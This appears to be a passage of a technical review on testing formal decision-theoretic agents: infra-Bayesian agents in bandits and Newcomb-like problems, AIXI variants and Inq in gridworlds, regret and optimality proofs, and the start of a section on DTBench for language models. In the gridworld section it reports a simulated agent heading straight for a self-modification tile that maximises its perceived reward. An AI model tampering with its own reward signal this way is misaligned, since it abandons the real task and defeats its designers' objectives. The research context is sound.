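Neither version settles which rule is better, because the result depends on who or what sets the probabilities, and the agent doesn't know that. Over 100 pulls of the first version, the infra-Bayesian agent earns 10 less than the uniform-prior agent if the true probabilities average out at the middle of each interval, and 10 more if both arms' probabilities are at the bottom of their intervals.

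### Newcomb's problem with a known predictor

The third test is Newcomb's problem with $1 in the transparent box and $10 or nothing in the opaque one. The predictor reads the agent's probability p of taking one box. If its accuracy is α, it predicts one-boxing with the probability

p(2α − 1) + (1 − α)

A perfect predictor therefore predicts one-boxing as often as the agent does it, and a predictor with an accuracy of 0.5 ignores the policy and tosses a coin. The agent's average reward is $10 times this probability, plus $1 for each time it takes both boxes:

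10[p(2α − 1) + 1 − α] + (1 − p)

Switching from always taking both boxes to always taking one changes the average reward by 20α − 11 dollars, where α is the predictor's accuracy. The best policy is therefore to always take both boxes when α is below 0.55 and to always take one when it is above. At an accuracy of 0.9, one-boxing earns $9 on average and two-boxing earns $2. At 0.55, every policy earns $5.50 on average. Aryal and colleagues simulated 1,000 episodes at each accuracy, and the agent chose the best policy throughout.

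Varying the accuracy is good design because the runs below 0.55 serve as controls for habitual one-boxing. The runs above 0.55 distinguish the infra-Bayesian agent from CDT, which recommends taking both boxes at every accuracy. The test can't distinguish the agent from EDT or FDT. Their threshold, 1/2 + s/(2L), is also 0.55 with these prizes, so all three agents would make the same choices at each accuracy.

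Aryal and colleagues reply that an EDT agent takes one box for the wrong reason, since it doesn't model the causal structure of the problem and can make mistakes in similar ones. They may be right about EDT, but an agent's choice of box doesn't show its reasons, so the evidence would have to come from one of those similar problems.

The test also leaves out the distinctive features of infra-Bayesianism. The programmers gave the agent the full table of rewards and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn and never updated its beliefs. The worst-case rule had no effect, because all the uncertainty had known probabilities. The agent took one box because it compared whole policies and knew that the forecast depended on them. An ordinary Bayesian agent that scored policies with the same information would have made the same choices.

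The same applies to Asymmetric Death in Damascus, where Aryal and colleagues report that their approach also finds the best policy. The trial-and-error learners of the previous section often failed to find it, but they had to discover the rewards, while this agent can look up the answer in its model. The list of candidate policies limits the agent's accuracy. If the list contained only multiples of 10%, the agent would go to Aleppo 70% of the time instead of two-thirds and earn 6.65 instead of 6.67. That loss is too small to matter here, but a programmer should report it.

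### Scenarios that separate the agent from EDT and FDT

The post *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* works out on paper what infra-Bayesian agents should do in several scenarios with a perfect predictor. In its model, the state of the world includes the policy that the predictor expects. If the agent deviates from that policy, the model treats this as a contradiction and ends that branch of the calculation. The agent tries to minimize its worst-case loss, and a branch that has ended contributes no loss, so the worst case is one in which the prediction is right.

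In Newcomb's problem, declaring wrong forecasts impossible leaves the agent to compare one-boxing with a full box and two-boxing with an empty one, so it takes one box. To some extent the modeller has built this answer into the model, but someone also has to tell an FDT agent which things depend on its decision procedure. The scenarios where infra-Bayesian agents differ from their rivals are more interesting.

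In XOR blackmail, for example, the infra-Bayesian agent refuses to pay because a policy of refusing has the lower average loss, whereas an EDT agent that has received the letter pays.

Another is counterfactual mugging. A perfect predictor tosses a coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $100. On tails, it gives the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. The coin lands heads and the predictor asks for the money. CDT and EDT both recommend refusing, because paying now costs $100 and brings nothing back. A policy of paying, however, earns an average of

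0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950

and a policy of refusing earns nothing. The infra-Bayesian agent pays. Its constants are what make this possible, because they keep track of what its policy would have earned had the coin landed tails.

An FDT agent also refuses the blackmailer and pays the mugger. To distinguish it from the infra-Bayesian agent, the experimenter needs the transparent-box version of Newcomb's problem. Suppose the infra-Bayesian agent would take only the large box on seeing it full, but the predictor wrongly expects it to take both. The large box is then empty, so the agent never gets the chance to contradict the forecast. It therefore cannot rule out this branch, which becomes its worst case. The large box may be empty whatever the agent plans to do with a full one. The agent therefore takes both boxes when the large one is empty, which secures $1,000, and is indifferent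 about what to do when it is full.

| Scenario, with a perfect predictor | CDT | EDT | FDT | Infra-Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | Take both boxes | Take one box | Take one box | Take one box |
| XOR blackmail | Refuse | Pay | Refuse | Refuse |
| Counterfactual mugging | Refuse | Refuse | Pay | Pay |
| Transparent boxes, both full | Take both boxes | Take both boxes | Take one box | Either |

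The last difference can disappear if the predictor sometimes fills the box by mistake. An agent that would one-box then occasionally sees a full box, and by taking only that box it contradicts the wrong forecast. If such mistakes happen 1% of the time, the possibility that the predictor has always been wrong about the agent, and that the agent has never had a chance to contradict it, has a weight of 0.99ⁿ after n episodes. This is 37% after 100 episodes and 0.7% after 500. According to *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism*, one-boxing on a full box becomes part of the best policy once there are enough episodes. An experimenter who wants to tell the infra-Bayesian agent from an FDT agent should therefore run few episodes and use a predictor that never errs, even though a little noise usually makes a scenario more realistic.

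These are calculations, and Aryal and colleagues' program can't yet check most of them, because the agent has to observe something, such as a letter, before it acts. XOR blackmail could be squeezed into a single step by having the agent choose at the start between "pay if a letter comes" and "refuse if a letter comes", but that version wouldn't distinguish EDT from the other theories. An EDT agent pays only because it has read the letter, and if it chooses before any letter arrives, it compares the average losses and refuses, as the other agents do. Aryal and colleagues name multi-step problems as the most notable of their next steps and say that some of the future work is already under way.

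### The trap bandit

The fourth test is the only one in which the infra-Bayesian agent both learns and faces uncertainty without probabilities. One of two arms gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. In a risky world, but not in a safe one, each pull of the better arm also has a small chance of losing 1,000.

The Bayesian and infra-Bayesian agents both start by assigning equal probability to each arm being the better one. A Bayesian agent also has a prior probability that the world is risky. The infra-Bayesian agent has no such prior and considers the worst case instead. Aryal and colleagues ran two kinds of Bayesian agent. The greedy kind pulls the arm with the higher expected reward. The other kind uses Thompson sampling, so it draws a hypothesis at random according to its current probability and acts as if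 it were true. Regret is measured relative to an agent that knows which world it is in.

| Worlds that are risky | Agent | Its prior for "risky" | Median regret | 95th percentile | Runs with a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | None | 9.6 | 144 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, greedy | 99% | 9.6 | 144 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, greedy | 1% | 609.6 | 960 | 65% |
| 99% | Bayesian, Thompson | 99% | 28.8 | 124.8 | 7.5% |
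| 99% | Bayesian, Thompson | 1% | 595.2 | 950.4 | 64.5% |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | None | 39.6 | 40 | 0% |
| 1% | Bayesian, greedy | 1% | 0.4 | 4.8 | 1.5% |
| 1% | Bayesian, Thompson | 1% | 1.6 | 6.8 | 1.5% |

The numbers are consistent with runs of 100 pulls and a 1% chance of catastrophe per pull of the trap. Such a pull then loses 10 on average from catastrophe but gains 0.4 over the other arm, a net loss of 9.6. The infra-Bayesian agent's median regret in mostly risky worlds thus equals the regret from a single pull of the trap, made before the agent had learned which arm was which. Its median of 39.6 in mostly safe worlds equals the regret from 99 pulls of the arm that yields 0.4 less.

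The figures of 609.6 and 960 measure expected regret, which depends on how often the agent pulled the trap, not on whether a catastrophe followed. One catastrophe proves that the arm is a trap, and the Bayesian agent then avoids it. The runs with the highest regret, 960, are therefore those in which the agent pulled the trap 100 times without causing a catastrophe. A benchmark that reported actual rewards would rank those runs among the best.

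In this bandit, the infra-Bayesian agent uses its rewards to avoid the better-paying arm. Let q be its probability that a given arm is the better-paying one. That arm is worth 0.3 + 0.4q in a safe world and 0.3 − 9.6q in a risky one. The agent goes by the lower value, which is always the second, so it chooses the arm with the smaller q. If its first pull pays, that arm is probably the better one and hence possibly a trap, so the agent switches to the other arm. If the first pull pays nothing, it stays. It never finds out that a world is safe, because the lower-paying arm behaves identically in both kinds of world.

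How much this separates the infra-Bayesian agent from a Bayesian one depends on the prior. If r is a Bayesian agent's probability that the world is risky, an arm is worth

0.3 + q(0.4 − 10r)

to it at the start. When r is above 4%, the bracket is negative and the greedy Bayesian agent also wants the arm with the smaller q. An agent with a prior of 50%, which many people would choose if they knew nothing about the world, would therefore begin just as cautiously as the infra-Bayesian agent. Aryal and colleagues tried only 99% and 1%. The first gave the same figures as the infra-Bayesian agent, and the second is below the threshold and wrong about 98 worlds in 100. The result shows that a badly wrong prior can be expensive, and that an agent with no prior about risk avoids that particular expense. It doesn't show that an infra-Bayesian agent does better than a Bayesian one with a cautious prior.

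The ranking reverses in the last three rows of the table, which Aryal and colleagues included to show the downside of robustness. Comparing two simple agents that already know which arm gives the higher reward shows roughly where the switch occurs. The cautious agent always pulls the other arm, and has a regret of 40 in a safe world and none in a risky one. The bold agent pulls the higher-reward arm until it meets a catastrophe, and has no regret in a safe world and an average of about 609 in a risky one. The cautious agent does better on average if more than about 6% of worlds are risky. Aryal and colleagues' two settings, 99% and 1%, are on either side of this threshold.

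The infra-Bayesian agent also depends on judgement about what the world might be like, because the programmer has to decide which worlds go into the set. Suppose the set also included a world where the *lower*-paying arm is the trap. For an agent that knows which arm pays more, the worst case is now 0.7 − 10 = −9.3 for the better-paying arm and 0.3 − 10 = −9.7 for the other. An agent that compares the arms one at a time would switch to the better-paying arm, and one that can randomise would toss a fair coin between them. One extra hypothesis can therefore change what the agent does, however unlikely it is, whereas a very unlikely hypothesis would have little effect on a Bayesian agent unless the stakes were enormous.

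An agent's regret also depends on how regret is defined. Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, treats this kind of problem as a game against an adversary who picks each arm's probabilities from a set, and measures regret against the value of that game, which is the most an agent can guarantee itself. In the trap bandit, that value is 0.3 per pull once the agent knows the arms. An infra-Bayesian agent that collects 0.3 per pull in a safe world therefore has no regret by Kosoy's measure, but its regret is 0.4 per pull by Aryal and colleagues' measure. Kosoy also proves an upper bound on this regret for certain classes of bandit, but *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* calls the general guarantees for infra-Bayesian learners "pretty weak" so far.

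The measure is part of a wider disagreement about worst cases. In the comments on *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism*, one reader asks how the theory relates to Joseph Halpern and Samantha Leung's proposal to minimise a weighted form of maximum regret. The reply is that the two rules differ and minimising maximum regret "doesn't work very well with learning", because in problems with several states an agent would need too much data. The bandit with intervals of 0.3–0.9 and 0.4–0.6 could show which rule an agent follows, since the rules favour different choices there even without learning. It could not show which rule would work better in a larger world.

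### Idealised Bayesian agents in gridworlds

Researchers had already built agents from a formal theory, AIXI, in richer environments and with rougher approximations. Marcus Hutter proposed AIXI in 2000 as a model of a maximally intelligent agent. It considers every environment that a computer program could produce, gives simpler ones a higher prior probability, updates by Bayes' rule and plans for the highest expected reward. No computer can run AIXI, because there are infinitely many environments and the prior cannot be computed. *AIXIJS* (Aslanides, 2016) presents a JavaScript program that runs cut-down versions of AIXI and several of its variants in a web browser. Aslanides writes that, to his knowledge, these were the first experiments to compare such agents in non-trivial settings.

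Most of the experiments took place in a maze on a 10 × 10 grid. One tile held a dispenser that gave a reward with probability 0.75 whenever the agent was there. The agents had to approximate the theory in two ways. They considered a small family of gridworlds instead of every computable environment. They also planned with Monte Carlo tree search instead of working out the best plan exactly. This search simulates a limited number of possible futures up to a fixed number of steps ahead.

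Each difference between the agents needed its own environment. Three of the agents sought knowledge instead of reward. Two of these valued observations that were hard to predict, while the third valued observations that changed its beliefs. One might expect all three to explore an ordinary maze. Aslanides separated them by adding a source of random noise. The first two kept observing the noise and stopped exploring, because noise is always hard to predict. The third explored normally, because the noise didn't change its beliefs.

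The results also depended on whether the dispenser was random. One variant acts on the simplest hypothesis it hasn't ruled out, which in this experiment was the one that placed the dispenser nearest the starting point. When the dispenser always gave a reward, this agent checked the tiles in order and did well if the dispenser was close. The Bayesian agent, which began with a uniform prior, skipped some of the nearby tiles to reach the deeper parts of the maze sooner. When the dispenser was random, the agent that favoured simplicity failed, because a dispenser that gives nothing on one visit can look like an empty tile, so no single visit rules the hypothesis out.

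An agent that used Thompson sampling did much worse than the Bayesian agent in the random maze. In 50 runs, it never found the dispenser within the first 50 steps, because it tended to commit to plans based on whichever hypothesis it had sampled. It still beat a simple Q-learning agent that explored at random. In another experiment, one tile let the agent modify itself so that everything it perceived gave the maximum reward. The Bayesian agent, which planned six steps ahead, looked for the dispenser until the tile was within that range. It then went straight to the tile and ignored everything else.

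Some of the differences came from the approximations and not from the theories. Aslanides gave the same Bayesian agent two different models of the maze. The first had one hypothesis for each place the dispenser could be, so finding it ruled out all the other places. The second treated every tile separately, so finding the only dispenser did not rule out others, and the agent kept exploring and earned less reward. A comparison between two theories would be misleading if one agent had the first model and the other had the second.

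Planning had an even larger effect. One agent knew the true environment from the start but never found the dispenser when its tree search could simulate only a few futures. Anyone who saw only its score might have blamed its theory. Aslanides had no good hypothesis for another result. In the random maze, with the first model, the Bayesian agent earned significantly less reward than the two knowledge-seeking agents that valued unpredictable observations, even though it was the only one of the three trying to maximise reward.

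None of these mazes contains a predictor, so they could not have distinguished CDT from EDT. They do show a problem with moving Aryal and colleagues' agent into larger environments. In a two-armed bandit, the program can calculate every value exactly, so a difference in behaviour must come from the rule, the beliefs or a bug. In a maze, it could also come from the search budget or the model. One precaution is to include an agent that knows the true environment and uses the same planner. If that agent fails, the planner is at fault and the run provides little evidence about the theories.

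## What a test can show about a property that has been proved

Researchers often recommend a formal agent because someone has proved a theorem about it, such as an upper bound on its regret, optimal behavior in the long run, or a minimum worst-case reward. Such a theorem covers infinitely many environments or an unlimited number of steps, but it applies only to the agent as mathematically defined, and only when its assumptions hold. An experiment tests a program, which may differ from that agent, in a few environments for a limited time. Successful runs therefore add nothing to a correct proof, but they can provide information that the proof leaves out.

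### Why limits, worst cases and regret resist measurement

An agent is asymptotically optimal if the value of its policy approaches the best achievable value over time, where value is expected future reward, discounted and scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Leike (2016) points out in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* that any finite number of steps is irrelevant to this property. An agent can have it even if it does nothing for a billion steps before it starts to learn, while one that acts perfectly for a billion steps can lack it if it then stops exploring. Finite runs also can't prove that an agent never converges, as conjectured for the learners that kept cycling in simulated rock-paper-scissors, since they might have settled later.

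In one of Leike's examples, a safe action gives a small reward at every step. Another action starts a detour that gives no reward at first but may give a much larger one from some unknown step onward. An agent that permanently stops trying the detour will miss the larger reward if it becomes available later. Suppose an experimenter watches an agent for 10,000 steps and sees it last try the detour at step 8,000. The record of the run is the same whether the agent would try again at step 16,000 or never.

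Low regret doesn't show that an agent is asymptotically optimal either. Leike describes a bandit in which one arm never gives a reward and the other always gives a reward of 1, and an agent that pulls the bad arm only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. Its regret is 10 after 1,000 steps and 20 after a million, which would count as excellent on almost any benchmark. But the agent never stops making these mistakes. With a discount factor of 0.9, each one puts the value of its policy at least 0.1 below the best value, so the agent isn't asymptotically optimal in the strict sense.

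A worst-case guarantee is a claim about a maximum, for example that the agent's regret never exceeds some amount in a given class of environments. Each environment tested gives only a lower bound on that maximum. If the highest regret in a test is 20, the worst case is at least 20 and could be far higher.

Random sampling supports a different kind of claim. Suppose an experimenter draws 300 environments at random and the agent fails in none of them. If its failure rate were p, this would happen with probability (1 − p)³⁰⁰. For a failure rate of 1%, that is

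0.99³⁰⁰ = 0.049

After 300 runs without a failure, the experimenter can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of runs without failure gives the approximate limit, so a limit of 0.1% takes about 3,000 runs. These limits apply only to the distribution that the experimenter drew from, and they don't show how bad the worst environment could be. If one environment in 10,000 is disastrous, 300 draws will miss it 97% of the time, and no number of draws will find it if the distribution gives it a probability of zero.

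Searching directly for the worst case often works better than random sampling. In the interval bandit of the previous section, an agent that always pulls arm 2 has a worst-case regret of 0.3 per step. If both arms' reward probabilities are drawn uniformly from their intervals 300 times, the highest regret is typically about 0.27. Checking the four corners of the allowed region gives exactly 0.3, because the regret can be proved to be greatest at a corner. Sampling gets much worse as the number of parameters grows. If a disaster requires each of ten parameters to fall in the worst tenth of its range, it will occur on average in only one of 10 billion independent uniform draws. A search algorithm that moves toward environments where the agent does badly can help, but without a proof that it found the worst case, its result is still only a lower bound on the worst-case regret.

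Measuring regret also requires the reward of the best policy, which the experimenter may not know. Suppose an agent averages 120 points in a 200-step maze where no step can give more than 1 point. If the best rival averages 135, the agent's regret is at least 15. It is at most 80, because no policy can score above 200. Narrowing this range requires knowing more about the maze. If the only source of reward is 12 steps from the start and gives 1 point three-quarters of the time, the best policy averages 188 × 0.75 = 141, and the regret is 21. The calculation is easy here, but it may be impossible in a complicated environment, where a regret bound would be most useful.

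### Properties that every policy has, and one that none has

A property can distinguish two agents only if one of them lacks it, and some impressive-sounding properties belong to every agent. A policy is Pareto optimal for a class of environments if no other policy does at least as well in all of them and better in at least one. Hutter proved in 2002 that his idealised Bayesian agent AIXI is Pareto optimal for the class of all computable environments. Leike and Hutter later proved, in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), that every policy is Pareto optimal for this class.

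If policy B were better than policy A in the sense just defined, there would be some history after which A is more likely than B to take some action x. The proof constructs an environment that reproduces that history, then gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent takes x and 0 forever if it doesn't. A does better than B there. The environment is computable, so it belongs to the class, which contradicts the assumption that B does at least as well everywhere. Every policy is therefore Pareto optimal, even one that repeats the same action regardless of its observations. One agent can still beat another in all 20 scenarios of a benchmark, but only because the benchmark leaves out environments where the losing agent would do better.

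AIXI's other claim to optimality depends on its prior. According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), AIXI has the highest expected reward averaged over all computable environments, weighted by the prior, but not the highest reward in every environment. Leike shows that this guarantees little if the prior is bad.

His "dogmatic prior" can make a Bayesian agent stick to almost any policy, such as always pulling the left arm of a bandit. For every environment that the agent considers possible, the prior includes a twin that is identical as long as the agent follows the policy but pays 0 forever once it deviates. Suppose the twins have a total probability of 99%. Following the policy never produces evidence against them, because each twin looks just like the original until the agent deviates. With rewards between 0 and 1, deviating is worth at most

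0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0 = 0.01

If the agent has learned that the left arm pays 2% of the time, it will pull that arm forever, even if the right arm pays 90% of the time. This is optimal by the standard of its own prior. Leike also proves that every computable policy, including doing nothing, is almost optimal under some prior. Tests of a Bayesian agent should therefore use several priors, since success with one may not carry over to another. Meulemans and colleagues note that extra exploration, for example through Thompson sampling, can fix the failure to converge.

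Sublinear regret means that the average regret per step shrinks to zero. No policy can achieve this in all computable environments, because some contain traps. In one environment, choosing A on the first step gives a reward of 1 at every step, and choosing B gives 0 forever. In another, the rewards are swapped. The agent can't tell which environment it is in before it acts. Over 1,000 steps, choosing A results in a regret of 1,000 in the second environment, while tossing a coin results in an average regret of 500 in either one.

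| Property, over all computable environments | Which policies have it |
|---|---|
| Pareto optimality | Every policy |
| Highest average reward under a prior | A Bayesian agent with that prior |
| Sublinear regret | None |
| Asymptotic optimality | Some, but not AIXI |

Leike concludes that asymptotic optimality is the only one of these properties that is neither trivial nor dependent on a prior.

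### Inq and two rivals in a maze

Asymptotic optimality has a strong and a weak form. In the strong form, the gap between the agent's value and the best value goes to zero with probability 1. In the weak form, only the average gap over the agent's lifetime has to go to zero, so the agent may explore forever if it does so less and less often.

Hutter conjectured that AIXI had the weak form of asymptotic optimality, but Laurent Orseau disproved this in 2010. A Bayesian agent eventually stops exploring because it expects to gain too little, and the environment may change after that. Tor Lattimore and Hutter then proved, in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011), that no computable agent can be asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, even deterministic ones. The difficulty is that an environment could run the agent's program to predict its next action, then reward only the other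 action.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, presented the first agent with the strong form for all computable environments, including random ones. They called it Inq, for "inquisitive". Inq assigns a probability to every computable environment and usually takes the action with the highest expected reward. Sometimes it instead follows an "expedition", a plan of m steps chosen to reveal as much as possible about which environment it is in. Its probability of taking the next step of a given expedition is the smaller of

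1 / (m²(m + 1)) and η × (expected information gain)

where η is a constant, and the gain is the one the agent expected when the expedition began. Inq decides afresh at every step whether to continue.

The proof first shows that Inq's prior leaves only a finite amount of information to gain, so its probability of exploring falls to zero. Inq keeps some chance of completing any expedition that would still be informative, so that probability can fall to zero only if no expedition would still be very informative. Inq can then predict the results of any plan of a fixed length, including the best one, and it follows the best plan nearly all the time. The proof assumes that the true environment is among those Inq considers and that Inq doesn't become more and more farsighted.

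Cohen and colleagues compared Inq with two agents that they describe as weakly asymptotically optimal. One, BayesExp, starts a phase of pure exploration whenever it expects to learn enough from it. The other uses Thompson sampling. It draws an environment, acts for a while as if that environment were the real one, and then draws again. The researchers ran the agents in Aslanides's program, using his maze with a random dispenser, and averaged the results of 50 simulations of 200 steps each. All the agents planned six steps ahead, using a tree search with 600 samples.

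On a 10 × 10 grid, the three agents did about equally well. On a 20 × 20 grid, Inq and BayesExp were again about equal, and both beat Thompson sampling. Cohen and colleagues suggest that the Thompson agent often drew an environment in which the dispenser was more than six steps away. Its planner then found no reward within reach, so the agent moved at random. The other two always had a reason to visit new tiles.

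This ranking doesn't match the theorems. Inq has a stronger guarantee than BayesExp but did no better, while BayesExp and Thompson sampling have similar guarantees but performed differently. That difference probably comes from the program's short planning horizon, which the agent in the theorem doesn't have. The maze also couldn't have separated the agents by their long-run behaviour because, as Cohen and colleagues point out, even ε-greedy exploration is asymptotically optimal in an ordinary Markov decision process. Their theorem matters for environments that never return to exactly the same state, such as a conversation.

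Inq's formula also shows how slow guaranteed learning can be. For a six-step expedition, the probability of taking each step is at most 1/252, so the chance of completing it this way is at most (1/252)⁶, or about 1 in 256 trillion. The proof requires only that this chance be above zero. In the maze, Inq probably did well because shorter expeditions and the ordinary search for reward also led it to new tiles.

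Cohen and colleagues warn that strong asymptotic optimality doesn't guarantee good results. If an agent destroys itself on the first step and gets 0 reward from then on whatever it does, its policy is as good as any other still available, so it counts as optimal. Leike adds that an asymptotically optimal agent has to try every possible trap, because a trap might hide a large reward. In an environment with real traps, an agent without the property may get much more reward, and a short simulation can measure the difference.

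### Checking the program, the assumptions and the speed

Since Inq isn't computable over all computable environments, Cohen and colleagues had to run an approximation with fewer hypotheses and limited planning. A programmer can test whether such an approximation still does what the proof requires. One step in the proof shows that the information Inq expects from an expedition equals the average difference between each environment's predictions and Inq's combined prediction. With three or four tiny environments, the programmer can calculate both quantities separately, and a mismatch would reveal a bug. Aryal and colleagues ran the same kind of test when they checked that an infra-Bayesian agent with a single a-measure matches an ordinary Bayesian one.

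A result that violates a theorem is especially informative because, if the theorem is correct, either the program has a bug or one of the theorem's assumptions is false. One violation is enough to show this if the bound holds with certainty. If the bound holds with a probability of at least 95%, the experimenter has to count violations over many runs. In 100 independent runs, there should be at most five on average, and the chance of 15 or more is less than 1 in 7,000.

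Simulations can also test whether a proof's assumptions hold. Leike proves that asymptotic optimality leads to sublinear regret if the discount function meets certain conditions and the environment is recoverable, meaning that the lasting loss from earlier mistakes shrinks to zero over time. In a small simulated environment, an experimenter can have an agent follow a bad policy for 100 steps, switch it to the best policy, and compare its expected future reward with that of an agent that followed the best policy throughout. Repeating this with 1,000 and 10,000 bad steps shows whether the loss is shrinking. Because the definition refers to the worst possible policy, trying a few bad ones can reveal mistakes the agent can't recover from but can't prove that there are none.

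Many theorems also assume that the agent gives the truth some positive probability, called a grain of truth. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) uses this assumption to prove that an agent which predicts its own returns, without modelling its environment, eventually comes within any chosen margin of optimal. For a Bayesian agent, the assumption implies that the reward it expects from its own policy should approach the reward it gets, which an experimenter can check. If a large gap persists, the truth may be missing from the agent's hypotheses. The absence of a gap is weaker evidence that the agent's beliefs are accurate, since the agent with the dogmatic prior correctly expects its arm to give a reward 2% of the time and is wrong only about the arm it never pulls.

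Experiments are most clearly useful for measuring how fast an agent learns. A proof of convergence may give no rate at all, and a regret bound may be too loose to matter in practice. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, for example, regret after T steps can't exceed T, so a bound of 50√T provides no information until T is above 2,500. For infra-Bayesian bandits, Kosoy proves lower bounds on regret and upper bounds for an algorithm called IUCB. A simulation could show where an agent's regret falls between such bounds for a bandit that someone wants to use.

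### When the truth is missing from the agent's hypotheses

An agent can't contain a complete model of a world larger than itself, so in practice the true environment will usually be missing from its hypotheses. David Matolcsi, in *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, shows that a guarantee may then be of little use. At each step, his agent can take a good action or a bad one, and the bad one has a higher loss. Its hypotheses are all bandits, in which the chance of observing 0 or 1 depends only on the latest action. The agent starts with the bad action and repeats it as long as the observations alternate 0, 1, 0, 1. Once the pattern breaks, it takes the good action forever.

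In any bandit, the pattern soon breaks, and the agent takes the bad action at most about 2.2 times on average. Its regret is therefore tiny, and it satisfies the usual guarantee. But if the real environment alternates between 0 and 1, the agent takes the bad action forever. Random testing would be unlikely to expose this. If 0 and 1 are equally likely, the chance that at least one of 300 runs keeps up the pattern for 20 steps is about 0.03%. Matolcsi admits that the policy is contrived, but it shows that low regret on the agent's hypotheses does not ensure sensible behaviour in other environments.

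Infra-Bayesian agents address the problem with partial descriptions of the world, called laws. A law fixes some regularities and leaves everything else to an imaginary adversary, whom Matolcsi calls Murphy. In one of his examples, the observation is bad at every step whose number is square-free (not divisible by 4, 9 or any other square above 1). The agent doesn't know this rule, but one of its laws is that every fourth and every ninth observation is good.

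To see how the law helps, suppose that a bad observation costs 10 and a bad action costs 1, and consider a policy that takes the bad action whenever it sees the square-free pattern. Under the law, Murphy can make two-thirds of the observations bad, for an average loss of 6.67 per step. By copying the square-free pattern, Murphy makes only 61% of them bad but also tricks the agent into taking the bad action each time:

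0.608 × 10 + 1 = 7.08

The policy's worst case is therefore worse than that of always taking the good action, and a guarantee of low regret under the law rules the policy out. A true but incomplete description of the environment is thus enough to protect the agent from this policy.

The protection depends on the agent considering a suitable law. If it considers only infra-Bayesian bandits, the guarantee still allows the policy that fails on the alternating pattern. A Murphy who could make the observations alternate could instead make them all bad, and the agent would then lose 10 per step instead of 6. Alternation is therefore never the worst case, so how the agent responds to it doesn't affect the guarantee. Matolcsi sees an improvement over classical theory, but he doubts that anyone knows which set of laws would be detailed enough for the real world and still small enough for an agent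 to use.

In one of his examples, an agent has learned that a hot stove always burns its hand. One day the rain stops and it finds a coin, and none of its laws can explain so much good luck. Its guarantees cover only worlds in which Murphy makes everything outside the laws as bad as possible, so they no longer rule out that the agent will touch the stove.

In the comments, Kosoy replies that an agent would touch the stove in order to explore, and that any agent capable of learning has to test hypotheses under which a seemingly foolish act is useful. Kosoy compares this to early chemists, who may also have looked foolish. Kosoy also expects that a prior can be both rich and practical to compute with, because simple deep learning algorithms work well in many areas. Matolcsi answers that his agent has already been burned many times, and that it's strange for a change in the weather to remove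 the guarantee. Kosoy grants that a regret bound doesn't rule out touching the stove, but argues that a natural algorithm would do so only if some plausible hypothesis gave it a reason to.

Kosoy then gives a small example that makes the issue measurable. Observation p has a loss of 0 and observation q a loss of 1, while action a has a loss of 0 and action b a loss of 0.1. The agent knows nothing about the environment. One policy always takes a. Another takes b after seeing p, and a otherwise. Murphy's best strategy against both is to send q every time, so both have a worst-case loss of 1 per step, and no policy can do better. But in an environment that always sends p, the first policy loses nothing, while the second loses 0.1 at nearly every step. A ten-step simulation in that environment would therefore tell apart two policies that have the same worst-case guarantee.

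Kosoy considered requiring policies to remain optimal when the environment contains a little noise, which would exclude the second policy here. Kosoy soon decided against making this a general requirement, because two laws can both be true of the same world even when no single policy is optimal for both. Kosoy tentatively concluded that an infra-Bayesian agent may sometimes have to touch the stove. The two therefore agree about what regret bounds imply but disagree about how much the gap matters.

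Since that exchange, *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) has extended a very general theory of regret bounds to infra-Bayesian agents. The post announcing it, *New Paper: Infra-Bayesian Decision-Estimation Theory*, describes the new bounds as "not quite as tight" as the classical ones. Better bounds don't by themselves answer the stove objection, since both policies in Kosoy's example already have the lowest possible worst-case loss.

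### Choosing for the right reason

Some claims about agents concern their reasons rather than their results. For example, Aryal and colleagues claim that an EDT agent takes one box in Newcomb's problem for the wrong reason, and no number of one-box choices could support that claim.

Testing more scenarios helps, but an agent could pass any finite test by reaching the right answers in some other way. Leike notes that a program could do well on a test of general intelligence by memorising what AIXI would do for the first k steps. The program's size provides some evidence against this. If each step has two possible observations, a 30-step test has more than a billion possible histories. A program of a few kilobytes that answers correctly for histories drawn at random must be calculating its answers. But different calculations can give the same answers, as those of EDT and FDT do in Newcomb's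 problem.

If the code is readable, an experimenter can check whether the program computes the forecast from each candidate policy or conditions on the action. If it isn't, the experimenter may still be able to change one quantity inside the agent. For example, if the agent stores the predictor's accuracy as 0.9, the experimenter could reset it to 0.5 and leave everything else the same. If the agent then switches from one box to two, its choice depended on that number, and if it still takes one box, it didn't. This test would identify an agent that takes one box out of habit, but it wouldn't separate an EDT agent from Aryal and colleagues' agent, since both use the accuracy.

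A complete account of the calculation does not settle whether the reason is a good one. A causal theorist could read every line of Aryal and colleagues' program, agree about what it computes, and still deny that a forecast already made is any reason to leave the extra dollar behind.

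## Tests on language models

A language model such as Claude or ChatGPT is a neural network that produces text, and its developers shape its behaviour with examples and rewards. Unlike the program of Aryal and colleagues' agent, its code contains no explicit decision rule such as CDT, EDT or FDT, so researchers have to infer one from the model's answers to questions and its choices in games.

Language models are convenient to test because a researcher can describe a scenario in a paragraph of English instead of building a simulated environment. They are also awkward to test because, unlike gridworld agents, they have almost certainly been trained on text about Newcomb's problem, including the arguments on both sides and many people's opinions.

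### What DTBench asks

The main test is DTBench (Decision Theory Benchmark), a set of 537 multiple-choice questions about Newcomb-like problems, in which an agent's decision is evidence about how similar agents behave. Decision theorist Caspar Oesterheld wrote most of them. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, 407 of them test capability. These have correct answers, which a second expert checked, and a model that guessed at random would get 40% of them right. The other 130 test attitudes and don't count towards the score because they have no correct answers.

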